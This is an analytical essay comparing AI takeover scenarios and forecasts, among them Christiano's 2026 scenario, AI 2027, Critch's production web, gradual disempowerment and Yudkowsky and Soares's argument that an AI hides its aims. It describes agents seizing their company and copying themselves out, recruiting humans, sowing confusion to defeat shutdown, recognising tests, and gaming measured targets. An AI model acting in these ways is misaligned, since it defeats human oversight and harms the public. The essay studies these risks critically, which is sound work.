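Christiano's scenario of November 2026, summarised in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), moves much faster once it begins. A swarm of AI agents inside a leading company gains effective control of it and copies itself to the outside. Billions of copies, each with superhuman abilities, take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet and then overthrow the US government. Christiano stressed that the timing was very uncertain but thought this could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months. The scenario resembles, on a far larger scale, a real incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

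In lectures in Toronto that month, he explained why a government might fail to stop such a swarm. AI systems could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against one another, Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. If a government then tried to shut the systems down, ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, the technology companies or the government itself. In *AI 2027*, a public scandal is followed by quiet, whereas in Christiano's version the confusion continues during the takeover and helps the AI to win.

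Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, though he gave these views as a private citizen. He gave several probabilities, which refer to different things.

| What might happen | Condition | Period | His estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI takeover | None stated | One year | Closer to 10% than to 1% |
| AI takeover | Developers go ahead at full speed | One year | Significantly more than 10% |
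| Superintelligence | Developers do not slow down | One year | About one in three |
| AI takeover | Developers build AI as fast as they can | Three years | About one in two |
| Misaligned AI stops people from living normally | None stated | One year | Perhaps 20% |

Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems are in charge and anyone who tried to stop them, even a president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes that definition and applies the one-in-two figure to the next three years. The 20% figure comes from *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) and covers collateral damage as well as death and enslavement. It is compatible with a 10% risk of takeover, because AI could wreck daily life without ending up in charge. Wilkins also applies the one-in-two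 figure to "the next year or so", which makes Christiano sound considerably more pessimistic than he does in Wells's account.

The estimates for a single year imply that superintelligence would be very dangerous. If a takeover that year requires superintelligence, and the risk at full speed is 15%, which would fit "significantly more than 10%", then superintelligence would lead to a takeover that same year in almost half of the cases in which somebody built it.

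Christiano's current view is also hard to reconcile with the slow takeoff he expected in 2018. If superintelligence arrives in 2027, it will arrive without the four-year doubling of world output he had in mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds that the world Christiano describes is, apart from its timing, close to the one he might have described in 2016. That seems right about the dangers Christiano emphasises, but he no longer describes the years of visible economic upheaval he had expected to come first.

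### The same four moments in different stories

The table compares both endings of *AI 2027* with Christiano's scenario. Christiano did not divide his scenario the way the table does, so his column involves some interpretation.

| | *AI 2027*, race | *AI 2027*, slowdown | Christiano, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First warning | September 2027 inside the company, October in public | The same | 2026, with incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in |
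| Last real choice | The committee's vote in October 2027, or China's offer soon after it | The decision to go back to a weaker model | Slowing down before AI research speeds itself up sharply |
| Point of no return | End of December 2027 | None, though few people hold power | Probably when the agents control their company and have copied themselves out of it |
| Visible takeover | Mid-2030 | None | The overthrow of the government, possibly by late 2027 |

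The stories differ most in the last two rows. In *AI 2027*, the takeover comes two and a half years after the point of no return, because Agent-5 gains more by waiting. In Christiano's story the gap is months or less, because the agents have already broken out and no longer gain much by hiding. The warnings come earlier in his story, however, and by his account the public has already had them.

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, by Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, covers about as much time as the part of *AI 2027* in which control is lost. *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution built around a reading of the story, presents it as fictional but plausible and based on current industry trends. Clymer offered it as a nightmare worth preventing and did not claim that it was the most likely future. Rudolf Laine's *A History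 of the Future* runs to 2040, so most of it belongs with slower scenarios.

The AI Futures Project's blog has also published a variation on *AI 2027*. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain enters 2027 with two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. *AI 2027* assumed that other companies trailed by three to nine months, and by the start of 2026 that gap already looked too large. The variation also departs from the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain finds out that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. A comment on the variation identifies its two main assumptions as resistance by Agent-4 and a US government that acts competently. Both are useful to vary. In the original slowdown ending, Agent-4 lets people switch it off even though it is much better than they are at AI research, which may be the most convenient assumption in either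 ending.

### Secrecy, doubt and a close rival

The stories differ in their dates and characters, but the decisive events nearly always happen inside a company. In *AI 2027*, ordinary company decisions keep outsiders from learning about them. OpenBrain has agreed to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release to outsiders, so the institute learns nothing about models used only within the company. OpenBrain also fires some employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they will talk. The company already depends on one of its models, Agent-4, by the time the public hears about it.

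The danger has so far been discussed more openly in reality than in the story of the fictional OpenBrain, where a whistleblower had to reveal it. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano, in a statement on joining the board, said rapid acceleration could lead to irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He then gave three public lectures on the subject. If people fail to respond to warnings like his, it will be because they were unpersuaded or unable to act, and those problems are harder to fix than ignorance.

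*AI 2027* gives the safety team a good case against Agent-4 but no proof, and the remaining doubt lets the committee make the wrong decision. The six members who vote to continue have a respectable argument. The committee would probably have voted differently if it had seen Agent-4 plotting in plain English. Christiano points to a real source of the same doubt, which is that current systems can already recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour to suit.

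A doubtful committee could wait if it had no close rival. Christiano considers it especially dangerous if an adversary already has the technology by the time the United States concludes that further development is unsafe. He told Patel that the companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano thinks fixing security would take months at least, and possibly 6 to 12. He thinks that may be all the time people have left, so he wants the pause to start now instead of when the danger is obvious.

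All this makes continuing look reasonable to the people making the choice. *AI 2027* depicts that choice as a formal vote, which may mislead, because a real company could continue without deciding anything. It could run the next training job on schedule while a working group studies the memo.

### Objections to forecasting by story

Each detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true exactly as told, even though it makes the story feel more likely. If a plot has ten independent steps and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. *AI 2027* has many more than ten steps. Its authors say that it is one of many possible futures and that they explored other branches while writing. They also offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

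This only partly answers the objection. Some details could change without affecting the outcome much. If China had never stolen Agent-2, for instance, DeepCent might have been further behind, but OpenBrain's leaders could still have found reasons to hurry. Other details matter far more, such as the AI's unreadable reasoning, without which the safety team would probably have won its argument. Estimating the probability of loss of control therefore mostly means estimating how likely the few essential steps are.

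Policymakers could also start from several different futures at once. *Advanced AI possible futures* presents deliberately varied scenarios and recommends using them to test whether a policy holds up across all of them. A government choosing a law would do better to use scenarios this way than to rely on a single one. But short sketches are less likely to expose the awkward details that writers have to work out in a month-by-month story, such as who hears about a dangerous model first.

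The plot also runs very smoothly, with a breakthrough or a new model arriving almost every month of 2027. *AI 2027* describes its forecast up to 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, because existing trends could be extended that far. In the story, AI takes about a year to go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to beating everyone at everything, but the paper says this could happen up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. The politics in the story fits only the one-year pace, because ten weeks would leave no time to set up an Oversight Committee and five years would include at least one presidential election.

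Forecasting becomes harder still after September 2027, because the authors have to invent strategies for an AI cleverer than they are. They compare this to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. They argue that a concrete guess can at least raise questions nobody had thought of, while the abstract claim that a superintelligence would find some way to win teaches nobody anything. That is a fair defence of writing the later chapters, though it gives readers little reason to believe them.

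The title *AI 2027* has caused confusion. At publication, 2027 was the authors' modal year for human-level AI, meaning the single most likely one. Their median years, by which they put the chance at 50%, were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% each to 2029 and 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% over later years. The mode is 2027 but the median is 2030, and the forecaster thinks the event probably won't happen in 2027. Lifland's actual median for a superhuman coder was also 2030. The authors added a note about this distinction in November 2025, seven months after publication, by which time many readers had presumably taken the title as a prediction.

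Kokotajlo's record gives some reason to take his near-term forecasts seriously. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, another year-by-year story. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit it with predicting that models would reason step by step, that developers would spend more computing power on running them, that the United States would impose sweeping controls on chip exports, and that training runs would cost $100 million. They acknowledge that it also got many things wrong. The successes are impressive, though Kokotajlo and his colleagues selected them. More importantly, Kokotajlo drafted a chapter on 2027 but deleted it, because AI in the story had begun to automate its own development and he found the result too confusing to predict. His record therefore covers the part of *AI 2027* that extends trends, but not the part in which people lose control.

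Kokotajlo has since moved his dates both later and earlier. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he argued that human-level AI could arrive by 2029. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 he expected superintelligence in 2027 after all. He then gave a more than 50% chance that an explosion in AI research would lead to AI surpassing every human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, who debated him and doesn't expect full automation until about 2040, put the chance at around 20%. They agreed that this difference was not huge, and that even at Erdil's figure the world needs a plan it doesn't yet have.

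## Automated economies that outgrow human oversight

In *AI 2027* and in Christiano's scenario for 2027, people lose control to AI systems that are working against them. People could also lose control without AI systems working against them, if thousands of companies each automate to keep up with their competitors. The point of no return would come when people depend on an economy they no longer understand and can't switch off without serious harm. This resembles gradual disempowerment but could take years instead of decades, because companies can copy software and build robots much faster than a country can raise and train workers.

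### Companies that trade mostly with each other

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes a well-known scenario of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In it, several software companies sell a "management assistant" that reads a business's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that it can also direct their staff and settle quarrels. Businesses that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces even some chief executives.

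The most automated companies can make deals faster than any company where a person has to approve them, so they increasingly trade with one another. They include builders, utilities, suppliers of materials and manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. One of them develops an engineering assistant that improves the management software. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, a group of companies that can keep operating without input from outside companies. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous payoffs.

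Each institution that might stop the web of automated companies fails for a different reason. Banks are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies and auditors lose the paper trail. Courts find no antitrust harm because they look for harm to consumers, who are getting plenty of cheap goods. The companies' own directors can't tell whether the machines are serving people or merely keeping them content. In another version of the story, the banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. A government could then shut the web down only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

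A single owner could do little to change an automated economy. Suppose the owner of a haulage company grows uneasy and puts human managers back in charge. Her quotes now take a day instead of a second, so her customers' purchasing software stops requesting them, and a rival has the contracts by the end of the week. She has complete control of her own company, but the wider network of automated businesses is unchanged.

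Critch compares such a process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. He tells two versions of his story, one in which managers lose their jobs first and one in which engineers do, and both end the same way. Changing the whole group's plans is sometimes easier than holding back one member, so rules that slow all competitors at once might work better than pressure on any one company.

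The weakest step in the story is from fierce competition to human ruin. A company whose AI really served its shareholders could compete just as hard and still spend the proceeds on things people need, such as farmland. The AI would also have good reason to warn the directors of the danger. The companies in Critch's story don't behave this way because their real goals are whatever early training happened to instil in their software. So the story does involve misaligned AI, though of a mild kind. Competition could make the misalignment worse. A board that reviews its AI's decisions every week might switch to once a quarter because its rivals have, and accept more decisions it dislikes. Critch recommends both giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and reducing the pressure to compete.

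### Good numbers and bad results

The first half of Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) explains how AI could go wrong in this way while every report about it looks good. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. For example, it is easy to test which message persuades a voter to support a candidate, but very hard to test which one helps the voter work out whom to support. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it widens the gap between what people can measure and what they care about.

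Suppose a city tells an AI system to reduce the number of reported burglaries. The system could plan better patrols, or it could redesign the police website so that reporting a burglary takes an hour. Both bring the number down, and the redesign costs less. If officials notice and start surveying residents as well, the system has a reason to make residents feel safe even if they aren't.

Christiano expects the same thing to happen across society. Companies that once profited by pleasing customers end up profiting by manipulating them and capturing regulators. Investors own shares in ever richer companies, but their advisers merely convince them that their money is having the effect they wanted. Laws appear to address real problems while making those problems harder to see. For a while people can correct the measures, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and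 corrections have to come from trial and error. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Some countries may try to slow down, but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that this period could look quite brief to an onlooker, with a robot takeover perhaps about a year after things go off the rails. The researcher Carl Shulman doubted that a half-controlled society could last. He argued that people who still had fairly well-aligned AI would use it to repair the damage, while people who had lost the power to repair it would lose nearly all control over the future. If Shulman is right, the stage in which people are losing control but could still recover is probably short.

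One objection is that people relied on bad measures long before AI. Companies pursued profit and politicians pursued votes, and courts, journalists and elections corrected some of the worst results. Christiano accepts that the early stages would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. His argument therefore depends on AI finding ways around the measures faster than people can repair them, and faster growth in the automated economy makes that more likely.

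### Robots that build robots

In the industrial feedback loop, AI-run factories and robots build more factories, robots and chips. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of the research group Forethought divide this process into three stages. At first, AI directs human workers, for instance by telling an inexperienced builder through an earpiece where to drill. Later, robots and factories make copies of themselves without human labour. Finally, machines build products atom by atom. They discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week.

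*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow once it no longer needed human labour. Binder uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity and ore an aluminium smelter needs. He calculates that these industries could produce a second set of industries like themselves, including the robots and chips that would replace the workers, in roughly a year, or well under two years if he allows for construction delays.

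Binder calculates that an economy with robot workers would double its output every 20 months, even if people kept half of that output for themselves. Today's economy can't grow that fast because there would be nobody to work in the extra factories. People also consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. With robot workers, nearly all output could go into expansion.

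The method has a good record. Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed it, projected in 1945 how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. But both the economy he measured and the one he predicted ran on human workers, and nobody has measured an economy without them. Binder's estimate also assumes that the economy is already automated. If human-level AI arrived today, he expects total output would take several years to double, because hardly any of the necessary robots exist. He doesn't think money would be the obstacle. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

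Current robot production gives a firmer idea of where such growth would start. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. They also estimate how much a surge in demand could speed up production, using cases such as American fighter plane production in the Second World War, which went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold.

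| What doubles | Doubling time | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid robots made per year, 2022–2025 | 6 months | Denain and Rivière |
| Four-legged robots made per year, 2022–2025 | 10 months | Denain and Rivière |
| Robotic arms made per year, 2022–2025 | About 8 years | Denain and Rivière |
| Arms, drones and wheeled robots made per year, after a surge in demand | 10–16 months | Denain and Rivière |
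| Electricity generation, after human-level AI arrives | About 4 years, then 2 | Binder |
| Physical output of a fully automated economy | About 1 year | Binder |

Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become far more useful and demand surges at the end of 2027. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. The current supply of precision gears for robots' joints would also limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. They consider it clearly achievable to make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausible to make 5 to 10 million.

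Ten million robots working around the clock would put in about as many hours as 40 million full-time employees, or a little over 1% of the world's workforce. So even on a fairly optimistic estimate, robots could take three years after demand for them surges to reach 1% of the world's work. The estimate assumes that ordinary engineers and managers run everything and that robots don't yet help to build robots. A superintelligence could presumably increase production faster, though it would still have to start with existing factories.

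These delays make the fastest version of the production web hard to believe. In that version, Critch imagines AI-run organisations that make deals with almost every major company within 150 days. By the end of the first year, their robots are building 100,000 houses a day. The deals could perhaps happen that quickly, since they need only software and willing partners, but building the houses would take enormous numbers of robots at a time when the first new robot factories would barely have opened.

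### How quickly inspectors fall behind

Suppose an automated sector starts at 1% of the size of the rest of the economy and doubles every six months, as humanoid robot output has recently done. At first, inspectors can check everything the sector does, and the government increases their capacity by 20% a year. In the table, the rest of the economy stays the same size.

| Years from the start | Automated sector (rest of the economy = 100) | Inspection capacity (start = 1) | Share of the sector inspected |
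| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 1.2 | 30% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.4 | 9% |
| 3 | 64 | 1.7 | 3% |
| 3.3 | 100 | 1.8 | 2% |

Growing from 1 to 100 takes about 6.6 doublings, so the sector matches the rest of the economy after about 3.3 years. After two years it is still less than a sixth the size of the rest, and an official could reasonably regard it as a niche, even though parity is only 16 months away. Starting at 0.1% instead of 1% would delay parity by only about 20 months. Slower growth would delay it more. At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, the sector would take 6.6 years to reach parity.

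Activity in the sector grows fourfold each year, while the government's capacity to inspect it grows only 1.2-fold. After one year, inspectors can check 30% of what the sector does. After two years, checking everything would take 16 times the original capacity, but the government has only 1.44 times, so inspectors can check 9%.

Oversight can sometimes work with low coverage. Tax authorities audit only a small share of returns, and a random sample of 1,000 transactions reveals a common fraud almost equally well whether it comes from 100,000 transactions or 100 million. Sampling is much worse at finding something rare. If inspectors visit 9% of factories at random, they have a 9% chance of visiting the only one that secretly makes weapons. They would also have to understand what they saw there. Inspectors would probably use AI to keep up, but then someone would have to check that the AI inspectors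 were finding problems and not merely producing reassuring reports.

### When AI could survive without people

While AI still needs human labour, people can in principle stop it by refusing to work. In January 2026, Cotra proposed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that forecasters watch for a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems that control enough physical infrastructure to keep copying themselves indefinitely if all humans suddenly died. They would have to maintain power stations and data centres, mine quartz and turn it into chips, and find substitutes when materials ran short. An AI that could run a power station wouldn't be self-sufficient if people were still running all the power stations.

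Cotra thinks AI could reach this point within five years and more likely than not will reach it within ten. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate as fast as they can because automation would make production faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready.

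In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate that forecast. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. Six years earlier, he had watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a lot since then, but most places still don't have them. He also points out that chip factories depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the machines, even with all the textbooks.

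Cotra replies that companies would train AI on this unwritten knowledge because it would be profitable, and that sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by experiment. She also thinks software limits today's humanoid robots more than hardware does. Lee considers the hardware a serious problem too, because a robot that breaks down every week isn't much use, however clever it is. His examples are good evidence of how slowly new machines spread when people design and sell them, but weaker evidence of what would happen after superintelligence, which might invent machines quite unlike today's robots. Cotra gives that possibility much more weight than Lee does.

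An AI might not need to be completely self-sufficient to take over. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI. If that number fell to a few thousand, a misaligned AI could perhaps recruit or coerce enough of them. Lee doubts that it would fall so far, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. For example, if AI needs a material from a mine in Chile and robots can't do one of the jobs there, a person has to do it on site.

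### What could slow it down

Energy is probably a more serious constraint than minerals. Binder notes that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would do little to slow growth. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. If countries also gave up coal and gas, he estimates that output would take nearly two years to double instead of one. At that speed, the sector in the table would need about 13 years to match the rest of the economy, which would give governments time to pass laws, see how they worked and revise them.

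Consumer demand is unlikely to run out soon. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But people who had lost their wages to automation might be unable to afford these goods. That would be a real obstacle for companies that sell to households, but a much smaller one for a production web in which robot factories mostly buy from mines, power stations and other robot factories.

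Permits and regulations could cause longer delays. Forethought's interview with Binder presents roughly yearly doubling as possible even under heavy regulation, which is hard to reconcile with Western factories that take more than two years to build. Binder accepts that regulation would slow deployment, but he thinks it wouldn't stop growth, because companies would move to places with looser rules and the countries that let them in would get rich.

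Some tasks may also remain beyond AI. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, since everyone who had lost a job to automation could do the remaining tasks. This assumes that displaced workers, such as accountants, could learn to do what robots couldn't, but even a fraction of that growth would be enormous. The remaining workers might matter more for control than for growth, because they could halt production by walking out together. To do so, they would have to recognise the danger at about the same time and give up their pay, perhaps while the economy was booming.

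The 1% in the worked example is an assumption, because none of these arguments starts from a measurement of how much of the economy AI agents already run. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In August, Binder wrote that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, but he compared watching Claude run a small store to watching a child run a lemonade stand. AI had therefore taken over most of one highly paid task but could not run even a simple business well. The production web needs AI that can run businesses.

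Agents could also spread widely without becoming independent. In one scenario from *The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, agents draft legal documents, manage hiring and negotiate contracts by late 2028. But they still need frequent guidance from people, and many rich countries report only modest increases in growth. Users who dislike one company's agents can often switch to another's. Companies adopt the same kind of software as in Critch's story, but here people continue to make the important decisions.

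If agents did become independent, owners and governments might still have working off switches, but the economic damage from using them would grow quickly. In the worked example, the automated sector produces about 1% of total output at the start, 14% after two years and 39% after three. Switching it off after about two and a half years would cut output by roughly a quarter, as much as American output fell in the Great Depression. A government that waited until then would have to cause a depression deliberately, while many voters were enjoying the cheap goods and experts still disagreed about the danger.

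## Why some expect a sudden loss of control and others a change over decades

As an economy comes to depend on AI, its government can at least watch the dependence grow and debate when to stop. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that the extra time would help much, because they think the decisive step would be sudden even if the lead-up were long. Some other researchers expect people to lose influence over decades, while others expect institutions to adopt AI so slowly that society has decades to adapt.

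### An AI that waits until it can win

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Part of their case is that a capable system with its own aims would hide them until it could win. For example, an AI might have a 5% chance of seizing power today, but an 80% chance in a year if nobody suspects it before then. If it expects its developers to shut it down after a failed attempt, its best plan is to behave well until then, and its developers could not tell it from a safe system by its behavior.

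Concealment also weakens safety tests. Say a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model is misaligned. If its tests catch nine misaligned models in ten and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 9%. If misaligned models hide so well that the tests catch only one in ten, a clean result lowers it only to about 47%.

Weaker systems will misbehave more openly, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this will help much either. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that the damage AIs do won't grow in proportion to their intelligence, and that there may be no behaviour that is both unmistakably alarming and survivable. They add that AI companies can't trace a failure to its cause, and instead retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. When fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers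 understood every component, so they could identify a likely cause, a worn wire near a leaky coolant line, and build a better spacecraft.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* that the speed of takeoff doesn't change the outcome. But they think a fast takeoff is possible, because gaining a single missing ingredient might be enough to put one AI ahead of the rest.

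A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists what happens before the first superhuman system as one of the questions they leave open. People who expect a slower loss of control think a lot would happen before then. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano thinks gradual growth would make the danger obvious while there was still time to prepare. The essay *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* argues for a very sudden jump. A reply to it argues that even an entirely new kind of AI would need enormous computing power in its early versions, so somebody with a large cluster would automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

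That is a good argument that people would see powerful AI coming, but a much weaker one that they would recognize the AI's goals, which is what concerns Yudkowsky and Soares.

A misaligned AI may have reason to act early, because companies replace their models every few months. If it expects a successor with different aims, waiting might cut its chance of taking control from 5% now to 1% later, rather than raise it to 80% next year. It should then try at once, even though it will probably fail in full view of its developers. Whether an AI has reason to wait therefore depends largely on whether its aims carry over to its successors. *AI 2027* assumes that they do, since Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve it.

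A failed bid for power by an AI system that was plainly trying to win would be strong evidence against the claim that the months before a takeover give no usable warning. A long period without such an attempt wouldn't settle the question, because the systems could be safe or could be waiting for a better chance. Researchers could learn more by training hidden aims into increasingly capable models and asking auditors who haven't been told the aims to find them. If the auditors kept finding nine in ten, the months before a takeover would probably give usable warning. If their success rate fell towards one in ten as the models improved, Yudkowsky and Soares would look right. Planted aims may be easier to find than aims that arise by accident, so the auditors' failure would be stronger evidence than their success.

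### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that requires no hidden plan. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people both because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because they need people to do the work. The second reason is easy to overlook because every known society has needed human workers.

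In the United States, workers have received around 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make coffee because people with wages want it. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, which limited the damage they could do before they ruined their own supporters. AI could end each of these forms of dependence on people. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, whose governments have less need to consider what their citizens think.

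A made-up country shows how this could happen without anyone becoming poorer. The state taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%.

| | Before AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National income | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 |
| Profits | 40 | 240 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 18 |
| Tax from profits | 8 | 48 |
| Workers' share of tax revenue | 69% | 27% |

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In an example of the relative kind, workers would earn as much as before and the treasury would have two and a half times as much money, but the finance minister would worry mainly about keeping the owners of AI companies happy. In the absolute kind, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many couldn't afford necessities.

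Kulveit and colleagues think that using a healthy state to repair a bad economy, or a healthy culture to restrain a bad state, could do damage of its own. Suppose people lose their wages and the government supports them from taxes on AI. The state then has financial power over its own voters. If it also regulates AI-made media to protect the culture, it gains influence over what those voters hear. Giving citizens more direct power over the state would help, but it would also leave the state more exposed to whatever AI-made media had persuaded them to want. Meanwhile, companies spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

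The early signs could also be misleading. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while as AI spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. A government watching wages for signs of trouble would see none until quite late.

Kulveit and colleagues give no timetable for gradual disempowerment, though people often take it to mean a process of decades. They note that societies can change radically within years, and they quote a 2024 estimate by Critch, who gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that ended in extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040.

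Those who expect a faster loss of control mostly accept the mechanism but doubt that it would have decades to operate. Shulman's argument that a half-controlled society wouldn't last applies here too. AI good enough to replace nearly every worker would probably also be good enough to speed up AI research, so the slow period would end early.

Labour's share of income would help show which timetable is right. A fall from 60% to 10% takes 50 years at one percentage point a year and five years at ten points a year. If the share fell by about a point a year through the 2030s, and AI research didn't accelerate sharply, a change over decades would look much more likely. A ten-point drop in one year would suggest that gradual disempowerment was happening much faster. If people lost control while labour's share was still close to 60%, the cause would be something else. The measure is crude, since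 labour's share could fall just because human shareholders got richer. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore also track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend unsupervised.

### Many small failures and one trigger

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes sudden and slow catastrophes by their causes. Kasirzadeh calls a risk decisive if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence, and accumulative if many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

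She illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and hackers can break into networks through people's refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The story contains no superintelligence, and a world without the earlier damage might have got through the blackouts.

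Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She argues that today's world is much more tightly connected and that COVID-19 showed how fast a local crisis can become global. But her hypothesis is about permanent damage, and most economies recovered from the pandemic, so the example supports only her claim about how crises spread.

She also considers the objection that so many interacting causes are impossible to track. She agrees that the complexity is real and says people should build systems to monitor it and use simulations to refine the hypothesis. That is reasonable, but until somebody specifies a threshold in advance, almost any run of bad years will seem to fit. The time axis in her diagram of the two risks is purely illustrative, and she doesn't offer 2040 as a forecast.

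Someone who expects humans to lose control within a few years could accept most of this account but object that it gives too little weight to AI progress. If models improve greatly every few months, the next incident may be worse because the AI is stronger, even if society is as resilient as ever. Recovery times would help show whether declining resilience or stronger AI was making incidents worse. Suppose regulators recorded how long banks, hospitals and grids took to return to normal after AI-related failures of similar size. If recovery took three days in 2027, a week in 2030 and a month in 2035, resilience would be declining as Kasirzadeh describes. If recovery stayed quick while each new generation of models caused larger failures, the speed of AI progress would be the bigger problem.

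### Whether adoption sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow change for a more hopeful reason. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, describes AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform society without behaving like a separate species. In fields where mistakes cost lives, they expect adoption to come decades after invention.

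Kapoor and Narayanan have since restated the view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations change more slowly than the technology, and that this will determine how fast AI has its effects. AI may find new drugs faster, for instance, while clinical trials still take years. They also ask whether drug testing could be faster, and they criticise the resistance to self-driving cars. If reformers like them succeed, some of the delay that makes their forecast reassuring will disappear.

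Forecasters who expect a faster loss of control reply that the danger starts inside AI companies, not in hospitals. An AI company can use its newest model for its own research on the day it finishes training, whatever the rest of the economy does. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also treats slow institutions as a reason for worry, because very fast AI progress would force governments to settle questions such as the rights of digital beings in far less time than their procedures allow. Slow institutions would delay both the benefits of AI and the response to its dangers.

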